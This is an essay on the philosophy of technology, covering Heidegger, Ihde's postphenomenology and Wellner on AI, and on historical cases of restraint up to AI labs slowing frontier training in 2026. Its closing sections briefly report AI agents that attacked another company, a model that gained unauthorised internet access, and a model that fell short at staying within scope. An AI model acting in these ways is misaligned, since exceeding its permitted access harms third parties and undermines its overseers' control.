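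This is smallest when g is 25, so a well-trained system predicts 25 hours for all these applicants, though none of them wants that. A manager who used the predictions to plan shifts would plan the wrong hours for every one of them. Shakeri acknowledges that engineers can use other methods that predict two separate groups, but objects that these methods improve the calculation without addressing whether calculation is the right approach.

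Fairness is a more serious case. Engineers who want a hiring system to be fair may minimise its error L(θ) subject to

d(G₁, G₂) ≤ ε,

where d measures the gap between the system's treatment of two groups, such as the difference in the proportions it shortlists, and ε is the largest gap the engineers will accept. This can prevent real discrimination. But it does not tell a rejected applicant why the system turned her down, or give her a way to object. Shakeri points to researchers who propose rights to contest decisions and obtain human review, and who want to involve affected communities in the design. Habermas would probably approve, since these proposals bring back the exchange of reasons.

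Shakeri identifies particular places in the training process where an assumption can pass for a technical detail. But it is an exaggeration to say that nobody debates these assumptions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score used by American courts wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Researchers soon proved that, when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can meet both standards of fairness. This was a public debate about which standard a system should meet, although the patterns inside a trained network are much harder to debate.

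Some of the paper's other parallels are loose. Shakeri compares softmax, a calculation that turns scores into weights that add up to one, with social conformity because it makes everything comparable on one scale. But a teacher who gives an exam 60% of the marks and coursework 40% also puts different things on one scale. Shakeri does say that the reading is interpretive and not an alternative to statistical explanations of why systems fail.

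Shakeri also claims that AI systems cannot question their objectives because they lack care, Heidegger's term for the way things matter to a being that knows it will die. But a language model can write that a target is badly chosen. Shakeri would have to reply that this is only more calculation, but gives no test for distinguishing calculation from care.

### Thomson on optimisation

Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, asks where the urge to calculate came from. He finds three meanings in Heidegger's phrase "the essence of technology". The first is that the essence of technology is not any machine, because the technological outlook came before the machines. The second is the present age's understanding of what it is for anything to exist. Heidegger finds this understanding in Nietzsche, for whom everything consists of competing forces with no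 purpose beyond continuing the competition. Thomson thinks this outlook produces an "optimisation imperative", the drive to get the most for the least. The third is what Heidegger calls being as such, the richness in things that exceeds any one way of understanding them. Thomson's example is Michelangelo, who found his David in a block of marble that a merchant might have priced by weight.

Thomson describes generative AI as intelligence without a mind, and worries that people will see themselves as computers. Someone who believes that thinking is only calculation may conclude that a faster calculator makes her obsolete. In the worst case, he says, people would lose the ability to see things in other ways and then forget they ever had it. This adds to the usual fears about AI because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its makers wanted.

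Thomson also defends Heidegger against the charge of quietism, the view that people should do nothing. Heidegger invites the charge by writing that human activity "can never directly counter this danger". Thomson replies that people should still solve the problems they can, but should stop assuming that control is the only meaningful response to technology. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help legislators decide which laws to pass.

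Thomson asserts that there is nothing it is like to be a large language model. Many people agree, but there is no accepted test for it. His claim that Nietzsche's metaphysics underlies the present age is harder to defend. Thomson says that philosophers pick up ideas already emerging in fields such as economics and biology, and he names Adam Smith and Darwin among Nietzsche's sources. If so, market competition may have produced both the philosophy and the urge to optimise. Dafoe could explain why firms optimise without mentioning Nietzsche.

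### One technology or many

Heidegger's critics object that he talks about "technology" as if it were one thing. In *A Hermeneutics of Technology*, a thesis on Ihde, Zorn (1994) follows the philosopher Richard Bernstein in accusing Heidegger of romanticism and of neglecting politics and practice. Ihde himself stresses that technologies are embedded in particular cultures. In a 1949 lecture in Bremen, on which he based the later essay, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He left the comparison out of the published essay, but his theory had allowed him to treat an enormous moral difference as secondary.

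Heidegger's best reply is that the essence of technology, which he calls enframing, is a way in which things appear to people, not a category to which machines belong. A turbine and a radio transmitter are not kinds of enframing in the way that an oak and a beech are kinds of tree. He can therefore accept any differences between machines that his critics point out. Thomson adds that Heidegger first recognised enframing in Nazi eugenics, which treated even human beings as material to control.

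This answers the objection about machines, but it still attributes one dominant outlook to a whole age. In 2017 the New Zealand parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person, in keeping with the beliefs of Māori who regard it as an ancestor. A hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from its headwaters. People in one country therefore see the same river as both an ancestor and a source of power, and they argue about how much water to divert. Heidegger says that other outlooks are in danger, not that they have already vanished. But the Whanganui settlement shows that people can strengthen one of them through politics, which his essay hardly discusses.

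### Whether anyone could test these claims

Heidegger's remark about tour groups illustrates another difficulty. If someone who admires the Rhine is only consuming what the holiday industry supplies, it is hard to see what evidence could show that she values it in some other way. Shakeri answers that an interpretation can be useful without being a hypothesis, as a good reading of a novel can. That is fair, but an interpretation cannot establish that technology has changed how most people think. To show that, researchers would have to compare people's assumptions before and after a technology arrived, or in places with and without it.

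Some narrower claims are easier to test, such as the suggestion in Habermas's account that people value a chance to give their reasons, and not only because it might affect the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. This supports the idea that being heard matters in itself. It also suggests that a welfare office could make its decisions seem fairer by inviting comments that have no effect on them.

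## The case that people and tools shape each other

Testing whether a technology has changed people's assumptions first requires a description of what it changes. The American philosopher Don Ihde wrote such descriptions for most of his career. Heidegger influenced him heavily, but Zorn (1994) notes that Ihde objected to Heidegger's choice of examples, which makes hammers and windmills look good and dams on the Rhine look bad. Ihde wrote about chalk, eyeglasses, television and heating systems, and asked how the world appears to someone using each of them. He and his followers call this approach postphenomenology.

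### Four relations

Phenomenologists study a person's experience of the world, which Ihde writes as "I – world". He puts technology in the middle, as "I – technology – world", and distinguishes four relations by adding arrows and brackets. Wellner (2024) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Need to Redefine Human Traits* that an arrow shows the direction of the person's experience, and that brackets either join two things that work as one or mark something that has receded into the background.

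In an embodiment relation, a person experiences the world through a tool:

(I – technology) → world.

Someone writing on a blackboard feels the board's roughness at the end of the chalk and hardly notices the chalk. Some hearing aids now use a trained network to separate speech from noise, and a wearer who is used to one listens to her friend without paying attention to the device. Ihde adds that people have to learn to experience tools this way. A new hearing aid is an annoying object in the ear until the wearer gets used to hearing through it.

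In a hermeneutic relation, a person reads a device to find out about the world:

I → (technology – world).

Someone in a warm kitchen can read a thermometer by the window and learn that it is freezing outside without feeling the cold. Similarly, when a machine learning system gives a chest X-ray an 80% chance of showing a tumour, a doctor reads that number as information about the patient's lung.

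In an alterity relation, a person deals with the device itself, as if it were somebody:

I → technology (– world).

Ihde calls a device a "quasi-other" if people can treat it as a conversation partner without believing it is a person. Toy animals and cash machines are ordinary examples, and a chatbot is the obvious one in machine learning.

In a background relation, the device works unnoticed while the person attends to something else:

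I → (technology –) world.

People rarely think about central heating until it stops working. A bank's fraud detection system checks every card payment, but most customers think about it only when it blocks one.

The relations are ways of using things rather than kinds of thing, so a single machine can be involved in all of them. A driver feels the road through the tyres, reads the speedometer and may plead with the engine on a cold morning, while for a child asleep in the back the car is just part of the background.

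### What tools amplify and reduce

Ihde (1979) argued that any use of technology is non-neutral. He meant that using a technology transforms the user's experience, not that technologies are inherently good or bad. In his account, a tool that amplifies one part of experience reduces another. Galileo's best early telescope made the Moon look about twenty times wider, but he could see only about half its width at a time. Television lets viewers watch a distant event from their living room, but they can't talk to or touch the people on the screen.

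A language model that cuts a forty-page report to one page lets a civil servant compare twenty reports in a morning, but she loses whatever the model left out. This loss is harder to notice than Galileo's, because he could see the edge of the telescope's field, whereas nothing on the page shows where a paragraph is missing. Mykhailov (2025) makes this point about AI in general in *Editorial for the Topical Collection “Postphenomenology in the Age of AI”*. He thinks AI intensifies the old pattern in which technology reveals some things and hides others, and often makes that pattern opaque.

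People can draw different conclusions from what an instrument amplifies. Galileo looked at the Moon through a telescope and concluded that it had mountains. Christopher Clavius, the senior Jesuit astronomer in Rome, knew what the telescope showed but thought it more likely that the Moon's surface was smooth and that some parts were denser than others. The telescope gave both men something new to explain and made some explanations much harder to defend, but the observations were not enough to decide between these two.

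This refutes the idea that a tool carries a person's intentions into the world without changing her experience. But it does less damage to instrumentalism than it seems to, because neutrality in Feenberg's sense concerns people's ends, and someone whose glasses slightly distort the edges of a room will probably want the same things from life as before. Ihde still has to show, from particular cases, that changes in perception lead to changes in ends.

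### A street bench

Ihde took his idea of multistability partly from a twelve-line drawing of a cube. Viewers usually see a box, but with some help they can also see a gem, a hallway or a headless robot, and each interpretation is stable once they have found it. He thought one technological artefact could similarly have several stable uses and meanings.

*A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation* (Wellner, 2024) discusses a 2017 book in which the American philosopher Robert Rosenberger applied this idea to street benches. A bench is a seat to an office worker at lunchtime, but it may be a bed to someone with no home. Wellner adds that people also use benches as counters for things they want to give away. A council that objects to people sleeping on a bench can fit armrests along the middle so that nobody can lie down. The office worker barely notices the armrests and may even find them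 comfortable.

A determinist has trouble with this case because the bench did not determine its own use, and the council had to alter it to get the use it wanted. An instrumentalist also has trouble, because the armrests work whatever the sleeper intends and whether or not an official is present. The case resembles Winner's example of the low bridges, but it does not depend on a biographer's report of what a dead planner wanted, because armrests in that position stop people from lying down whatever the council's reasons for fitting them.

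Multistability has limits. In *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, Romele (2024) recalls Umberto Eco's example against philosophers who think interpretation is entirely free. A screwdriver can drive a screw or open a parcel, but it is too long and sharp to clean ears with.

Wellner thinks AI systems differ from benches because they respond differently to different users, and even to the same user at the same time and place. This matters politically because it can hide unequal treatment. Anyone who passes a bench can see the armrest that stops people from lying down, but an applicant rejected by a hiring system sees only her own result and may never suspect that the system treats other people differently.

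### Ihde on control

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde moved from studying individual users to studying whole cultures. Zorn traces this change to Ihde's travels. In 1982 Ihde ran a seminar in Bogotá, where people often regarded science and technology as a single import that damaged local practices. Later that year he visited South Africa, where many people hoped that technology would let them leap into the twenty-first century. His earlier work had not prepared him for either attitude, and he had to rewrite the Bogotá programme while he was teaching it.

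Ihde discusses control in the chapter on cultures, in a section whose title puts "controlling" in quotation marks. The next section covers the multistable ways in which cultures and technologies fit together. In Zorn's account, Ihde rejects the question of whether people control technology or technology controls them. Both answers assume two separate parties, one of which must be in charge. For Ihde, technology matters only as part of human practice, and no human culture has ever been without it. English is a helpful comparison. Nobody controls it, although broadcasters and teachers influence it and every speaker can coin a word. It would be odd to conclude that English controls its speakers, even though some thoughts are easier to express in it than others.

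Ihde illustrates how cultures take up technology with the empty sardine tins that Australian explorers left in the New Guinea highlands in the 1930s. The people who lived there ignored the tins' original purpose and made them into elaborate headdresses for special occasions. But the tins needed no upkeep. A country that imports a power station also needs foreign engineers, spare parts and usually a loan, so it has far less freedom to decide what the station is for.

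In the last part of the book, Ihde discusses what he calls decisional burden. With reliable contraception, for example, couples who once simply had children now have to decide whether and when to have them. The technology gave them one more choice, where a determinist would expect it to leave them with fewer, but they did not choose to have that choice or the worry of making it.

Ihde is right that "humanity versus technology" is a poor description of any real conflict. But his answer leaves narrower questions open, such as whether a particular bank could switch off its fraud detection tomorrow, and whether its customers could make it do so. The power claim is most plausible about particular makers and systems, and rejecting the general question doesn't refute that version.

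### Swer's reading of the debate

Swer uses Ihde's relations to explain why instrumentalists and determinists keep talking past each other. He thinks each side has generalised from one of the three main relations in Ihde's 1979 version: embodiment, hermeneutic and background.

Instrumentalists base their view of technology on embodiment, the experience of acting through a tool without noticing it. A carpenter using a good hammer feels only her own intention reaching the nail. If most of her experience of technology were like this, the idea that technology might have its own direction would seem absurd. Yet even a good hammer amplifies some parts of her experience and reduces others, so it is never completely transparent.

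According to Swer, determinists take hermeneutic relations as their model. One of Ihde's examples is an engineer who watches the dials of a university's heating and cooling systems. She knows the buildings through machinery she has to interpret, so she might naturally ask how far it limits what she can know and do. From there, it is easy to start treating the machinery as a being with intentions. Swer compares determinists and their opponents to people at a window. The opponents look straight through and deny that there is any glass, while the determinists see a reflection and think there is something inside the glass.

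Swer thinks the most serious determinist worry concerns background relations. A person in a background relation neither looks through the technology nor looks at it, so nothing prompts her to ask what it does. Each new system also changes the material surroundings in which she makes her other choices. Swer writes that technology is "not just something you use or 'read', but something you live". If a town puts its shops beside a motorway, a resident who has never driven must still plan her week around cars.

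Swer then proposes a different division, between technological idealists and materialists. Idealists treat technology as essentially a form of knowledge. Swer puts both ordinary instrumentalists and Ellul in this group, and says they disagree only about whether technical thinking has spread beyond its proper area. Materialists, such as Winner, begin with things and practices. They point out that people have to rebuild streets and change their working hours to suit a large system, and that somebody chose its design. On this reading, the materialists whom critics call determinists want to make people more aware of their power to choose. They blame harmful effects on badly made systems rather than on an inner logic of technology.

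Someone might object that this turns the philosophy of technology into ordinary politics. Swer partly accepts the objection, but replies that the subject is still useful if it shows people that decisions governments and companies treat as private technical matters are public ones.

His argument explains the appeal of each position better than it explains who holds it. Ellul is the most famous determinist, but if Swer is right to call him an idealist, he got his view from thinking about methods, not from reading dials. Heilbroner got his from the history of invention. A view can also be true even if people believe it because of the machines they use.

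The argument establishes that feeling in control of a hammer is not evidence that people control an electricity grid. But it leaves open who has power over a technology, as the heating example shows. The students experience the heating as background and the engineer reads its dials, but the university's finance director may have set the temperature. He could work in another city and never touch a radiator or a dial. None of Ihde's relations would identify him, because they classify how people experience a technology, and he need not experience the heating at all. Swer sees that someone has to identify whoever is running the machine and hold them to account, but doing so requires records such as contracts, budgets and minutes of meetings.

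### Verbeek's mediation theory

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed Ihde's relations into a general theory of mediation, by which he means the way a technology changes what its user perceives and does. Using the technology also helps make her a certain kind of person, with certain responsibilities.

His best-known case is ultrasound scanning in pregnancy. *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2021) summarises his view that the scanner presents the fetus as a patient, the womb as a potentially dangerous place, and the parent who is not pregnant as a caretaker. If a scan can show signs of a serious condition, the parents also have to decide whether to look for them and what to do about the result. The scanner doesn't make this decision, and couples decide differently, but even a couple who had never had an opinion about prenatal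 testing now need one. The scanner therefore affects people's ends as well as their perception, a step that Ihde's general argument lacked.

Verbeek concludes that people can't be free of technological influence, and that freedom must consist partly in how they deal with it. He follows the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who thought people could work on themselves even inside structures of power. For example, an expectant couple could decide in advance which findings they want to hear about. This is a sensible account of what an individual can do, but Maas's republican definition of freedom is much more demanding, since it would also require that the couple have some say over the hospital's screening policy.

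Mediation theory also adds to Ihde's list. Verbeek describes cyborg relations, in which an implant such as a pacemaker merges with the body, and immersion relations, in which a room full of sensors responds to the people inside it. In composite relations, a device shows something human senses cannot detect, as a camera does with a very long exposure.

Machine learning adds a complication because the results of mediation can become training data. Benjamin and colleagues use the term "pattern leakage" for cases where patterns in a model alter the world the model is meant to represent. The invented video platform has this problem, since its rankings affect the viewing records it learns from next.

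### Systems that interpret

Ihde's arrows always start from the person. Wellner's guide to AI regulation proposes reversing them, because many AI systems analyse people and act on the results. Wellner also replaces "technology" with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset", since the algorithm has access to the world only through data.

| Ihde's relation | Wellner's version for AI | Schema | Example |
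|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | Algorithmic bodily relations | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | Face recognition at a border gate |
| Hermeneutic | Maximum opacity | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | A ranked news feed |
| Alterity | "Her" | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | Suggested replies to an email |
| Background | Background collection | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | Analysis of browsing history |

A traveller at a border gate illustrates the first row. The system uses a camera to examine his face, but he does not look through the camera at anything himself. The system attaches a name to his face and keeps the gate shut if it finds no match. The new picture may then join the dataset. Wellner's other example in this row is software that infers a person's mood from how fast he types. Investment banks have used such software to restrain their brokers during violent market movements.

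Replacing the world with a dataset matters because the two can differ. In 2021 the research group AlgorithmWatch looked at data that developers use to train French–English translation systems. Women in parliament and government appeared in the data about a fifth as often as their male colleagues, although women then made up two in five members of the French parliament and half the ministers. Wellner found that translation systems tend to use masculine forms over feminine ones. A user may assume that the masculine form reflects the original text.

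Wellner calls the new balance "relegation", meaning a delegation that the system imposes on users who cannot resist it. The term fits the traveller well but some of her other cases badly. She reports that WhatsApp's suggestions in Hebrew often turn a feminine word into a masculine one, and that a woman has to keep rejecting them. That is tiresome and unfair, but she can reject them, while someone stopped at a gate can't get through. The reversed arrow covers both cases, and also some very simple machines, such as a fairground height bar that measures children and excludes some. The important difference is that a parent can read the height on the bar, whereas nobody wrote the rule by which a trained network sorts people.

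Mykhailov summarises other papers in the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* that focus on language models. Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren argue that a language model is an interpreter, so its output is an interpretation and not a neutral report. Selin Gerlek and Sebastian Weydner-Volkmann study ChatGPT's interface and point out that people greet and thank the system as they would a person. Stefania Matei looks at history. An encyclopedia gives every reader the same account of an event, while a language model can adapt its account to the person who asks, which makes the past seem more fluid.

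When a tenant asks a chatbot to explain a clause in her lease, she is doing something different from reading a thermometer. She interprets the answer, but the answer already depends on how the model has processed the clause. If she doubts a thermometer, she can learn the rule that connects heat to the height of the liquid. There is no comparable rule for the model, although she can compare its answer with the lease or ask a lawyer. This difference exists whether or not the model understands anything. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren would need much more than this difference to show that the model understands the lease as a lawyer does.

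Luca Possati, another contributor, complains that postphenomenologists say too little about breakdowns, which he calls "anti-mediation". He thinks errors can teach people where a system's limits are. This only works if somebody recognises the error, and a false but confidently worded account of a lease may be harder to recognise than a broken hammer because it can look exactly like a true one.

Wellner's chapter on human traits gives an example of people and tools shaping each other. Psychologists and philosophers have often compared attention to a searchlight that picks out one object at a time. Wellner argues that engineers built this picture into the "attention" of machine learning systems, and that people may then come to understand their own minds in the same way. She prefers a picture in which someone crossing a busy street attends to the cars, the holes in the road and her plans for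 the evening all at once.

The history is plausible, but attention in current language models is not much like a searchlight. For each word, the model computes a weighted sum,

y = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each v is a list of numbers that represents one word in the text and the weights w add up to one. The model can spread the weight over many words, and it usually makes several such sums side by side, with different weights in each. Engineers borrowed the word from psychology and then built something that worked, whether or not it matched the metaphor. It is actually closer to Wellner's picture than to the one she criticises.

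### What the single artefact leaves out

The most common criticism of postphenomenology is that it focuses too closely on the device. In *Ecological Hermeneutic Phenomenology*, Blok (2024) uses dairy farming as an example. Farmers used to manage their animals as a herd. With sensors and software they can care for each cow individually, but they also spend more time managing data and less time in the barn. A postphenomenologist can describe this change, ask whether the sensors hurt the cows, and recommend storing the data in a way that gives farmers more control.

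Blok thinks such an analysis misses the larger change, in which soil, weather, animals and farmers all come to count as data. He sees a liberal faith in progress behind the focus on particular devices, because that focus suggests that a good designer can fix whatever is wrong. A designer can't fix the economic and political structure of farming. He adds that Heidegger made the opposite mistake and ignored how particular inventions, such as the steam engine, change an age.

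Romele argues that postphenomenologists attend to material things but set aside the social and cultural conditions that often determine how people experience them, a problem he calls "materialist idealism". His best evidence comes from a centre for people with artificial legs. He found a rigid frame, a plastic socket, a silicone liner and often several special socks, with sweat collecting in the gaps, rather than the merging of leg and body that Verbeek's cyborg relation would suggest. Amputees had to clean or change the liner at least three times a day. To the extent that patients did feel at one with the leg, he thinks images of enhanced humans from the surrounding culture had helped.

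These observations come from one centre, and Verbeek's account would fit a pacemaker better, since its owner can forget it for months. Romele himself learned about the socks and the sweat by looking very closely at a single artefact, so his own work supports the method he criticises. He also asked about the ideas that patients and staff brought with them. Similarly, he argues that someone who treats AI only as a technology will not understand how far its present form depends on an economy that favours consumption and waste.

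Ihde anticipated some of this. He distinguished microperception, what a person sees and hears, from macroperception, the cultural understanding that surrounds it, and said that neither occurs without the other. Romele complains that Ihde's followers developed the half of his theory about individual users and neglected the half about cultures. He compares the result to a lintel resting on one pillar, and calls the project failed rather than unfinished. Blok doubts that Ihde ever explained how the two halves connect.

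Postphenomenologists have replied mainly by doing more political work. Rosenberger's study of benches is about who may use a city. In 2020 Verbeek set out three ways technologies enter politics: they affect who has power over whom, shape the public spaces where people meet and argue, and influence which issues people argue about. A ranked news feed does all three. Wellner uses Verbeek's scheme to advise regulators, and suggests that the law should treat a camera that identifies people at a demonstration differently from one that identifies shoppers. The device might be the same in both places, so her proposal depends on something other than the device.

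These replies show that an interest in artefacts is compatible with an interest in power, but not that the four relations, or Wellner's revisions of them, are enough to identify that power. Rosenberger, for example, knew about homelessness before he looked at the armrests. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence for Blok's alternative, that everything now appears as data. His farming example would be easier to investigate if it concerned money. Suppose the only dairy in a district buys milk only from farms that share their sensor readings. A farmer there could fully understand how the sensors have changed her view of the herd, and think of better uses for them, but she would still have to share the readings or find another living.

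## Can makers refuse or slow a technology?

A dairy farmer with only one buyer can't easily refuse that buyer's sensors, but the firm that makes the sensors could have decided not to build them. Makers seem able to refuse a technology in a way that users can't, and the main positions disagree about what happens when makers try to do so.

An instrumentalist expects makers to stop whenever they decide to. Ellul expects them to resist for a while and then adopt the more efficient method. Dafoe thinks they can refuse a technology if it brings little advantage over rivals or if the rivals refuse it too, but will otherwise adopt it or fall behind. Defenders of social shaping expect refusals to be fairly common and to depend on who can influence the decision. Hughes would add that refusal is easiest early on, before anyone has built the factories. Heidegger's followers would expect people to argue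 about risks and costs, but rarely about whether the technology is worth wanting. Ihde's work on multistability suggests that people will refuse particular uses of a technology and keep the rest.

### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, started the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to look for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. They might have had ethical objections, for example, or worried about people who would have no way to seek redress. These criteria exclude a firm that drops a product because nobody will buy it, and an army that gives up a weapon because it might poison its own soldiers.

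In her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace listed valuable technologies that people may have refused or slowed, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. She also listed several weapons, but added that these might not be useful. Such a list can show that people sometimes refuse valuable technologies, but not how often, because ideas rejected early leave few records and the list omits technologies that everyone adopted.

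### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in November 1969. Officials had advised him that germs act slowly, depend on the weather and add little to a nuclear arsenal. Biological weapons are also cheap, so a country with nuclear weapons had good reason to want everyone else to give up biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it did not set up inspections.

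The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, hiding much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating as well.

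Dafoe's theory explains well why the Americans gave up weapons they did not much need and why the Soviets cheated when nobody could check. It explains a little less well why the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage from two decades of secret work, and why the United States did not rebuild its arsenal when it found out. The weapons were probably as unhelpful as Nixon's advisers had said. If so, his decision is a poor example of a country refusing a useful technology.

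### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. He's work also led to the birth of a third child, but no other scientist has publicly confirmed such a birth.

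This restraint has held even though the work is easy to hide. An ordinary fertility clinic could do it, and nobody can tell by looking at a child that a gene has been edited. He Jiankui's experiment became public partly because a journalist found its entry in a register of clinical trials, and partly because he wanted the credit.

Scientists who hold back are largely worried about the children and their descendants, so this case fits AI Impacts' definition better than Nixon's decision does. But the temptation to edit embryos has been fairly weak. Most couples who carry a serious inherited disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. A government that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait twenty years for the results, and nobody yet knows how to produce them. The commercial temptation may be growing, since in 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced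 that it had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing.

### Supersonic passengers

Airliners had become faster for decades, and in the early 1960s supersonic airliners seemed the natural next step. In 1964 the American aviation regulator sent jets over Oklahoma City to test whether people would get used to sonic booms. After six months and more than 1,200 booms, about a quarter of residents said they could not live with them. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land.

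Congress seems to have resisted a temptation, because most people who would have heard the booms would never have bought a ticket, though the temptation may not have been very large. The Anglo-French Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, roughly halved the time of an Atlantic crossing, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and only British Airways and Air France bought any.

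Britain's government considered cancelling Concorde in 1964, but its treaty with France had no exit clause, so it continued with an aircraft it expected to lose money. Dafoe and Ellul would both find this hard to explain, because Dafoe would look for pressure from a rival and Ellul for a gain in efficiency, whereas the obstacle to cancelling was a legal agreement between allies.

### Why these refusals lasted

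| | Advantage to the adopter | Capable actors | Ease of detection | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | Small for nuclear powers | Dozens of states | Hard | In the United States, since 1969; in the Soviet Union, it never began |
| **Edited babies** | Small and slow to appear | Many clinics and laboratories | Hard | No confirmed births outside He's experiment since 2018 |
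| **Supersonic airliners** | Hours saved, at high cost | A few manufacturers | Very easy | American ban over land from 1973; President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |

None of these technologies gave its adopters a large, quick advantage. The cases therefore fit Dafoe's theory but don't test its boldest implication, that nobody can refuse a decisive technology for long. The number of capable actors seems to matter less than one might expect, since restraint has held among many fertility clinics but failed in a single government. Ease of detection doesn't reliably predict restraint either. Inspection was equally difficult for gene editing and secret weapons, but the results differed because a scientist who edits a baby's genes usually wants recognition, while a state with a secret weapon does not.

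In all three cases, people refused one use and kept the underlying technology. Laboratories still grow anthrax to develop vaccines, some researchers edit embryos that they will never implant, and air forces fly faster than sound. Ihde's approach predicts this pattern better than the others. The pattern is also a reason to doubt that any refusal is final, because people who continue the permitted use retain the knowledge needed for the forbidden one.

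### AI companies in 2026

AI is a harder test because its makers expect a large advantage soon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear example of Dafoe's argument about competition, since Anthropic was making its willingness to pause depend on its lead.

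In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". That month OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked another company. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), part of the training stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

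In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents suggested that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much from such weak models, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

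Under Amodei's three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on.

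The American government did not want a slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) describes Trump's position at the end of September. He and six technology companies did sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

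Meanwhile OpenAI had again stopped training its most capable models, after one of them gained limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), after the company had cut off internet access and repaired flaws that its own test agents had found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days.

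OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

### Anthropic speeds up and then waits

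Anthropic kept training models while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, documented this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic had completed three training runs for unreleased models between July and October. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

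Outsiders can't fully check this finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may be sincere about both reasons, but they show how competition makes restraint harder to verify.

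On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its parameters from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. If each of the three models that METR described had advanced the frontier, the waits would have totalled six weeks, though researchers could have kept using older models during them.

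In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he also describes how competition can spread restraint. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence in order to set this example, and that its racing encourages others to race.

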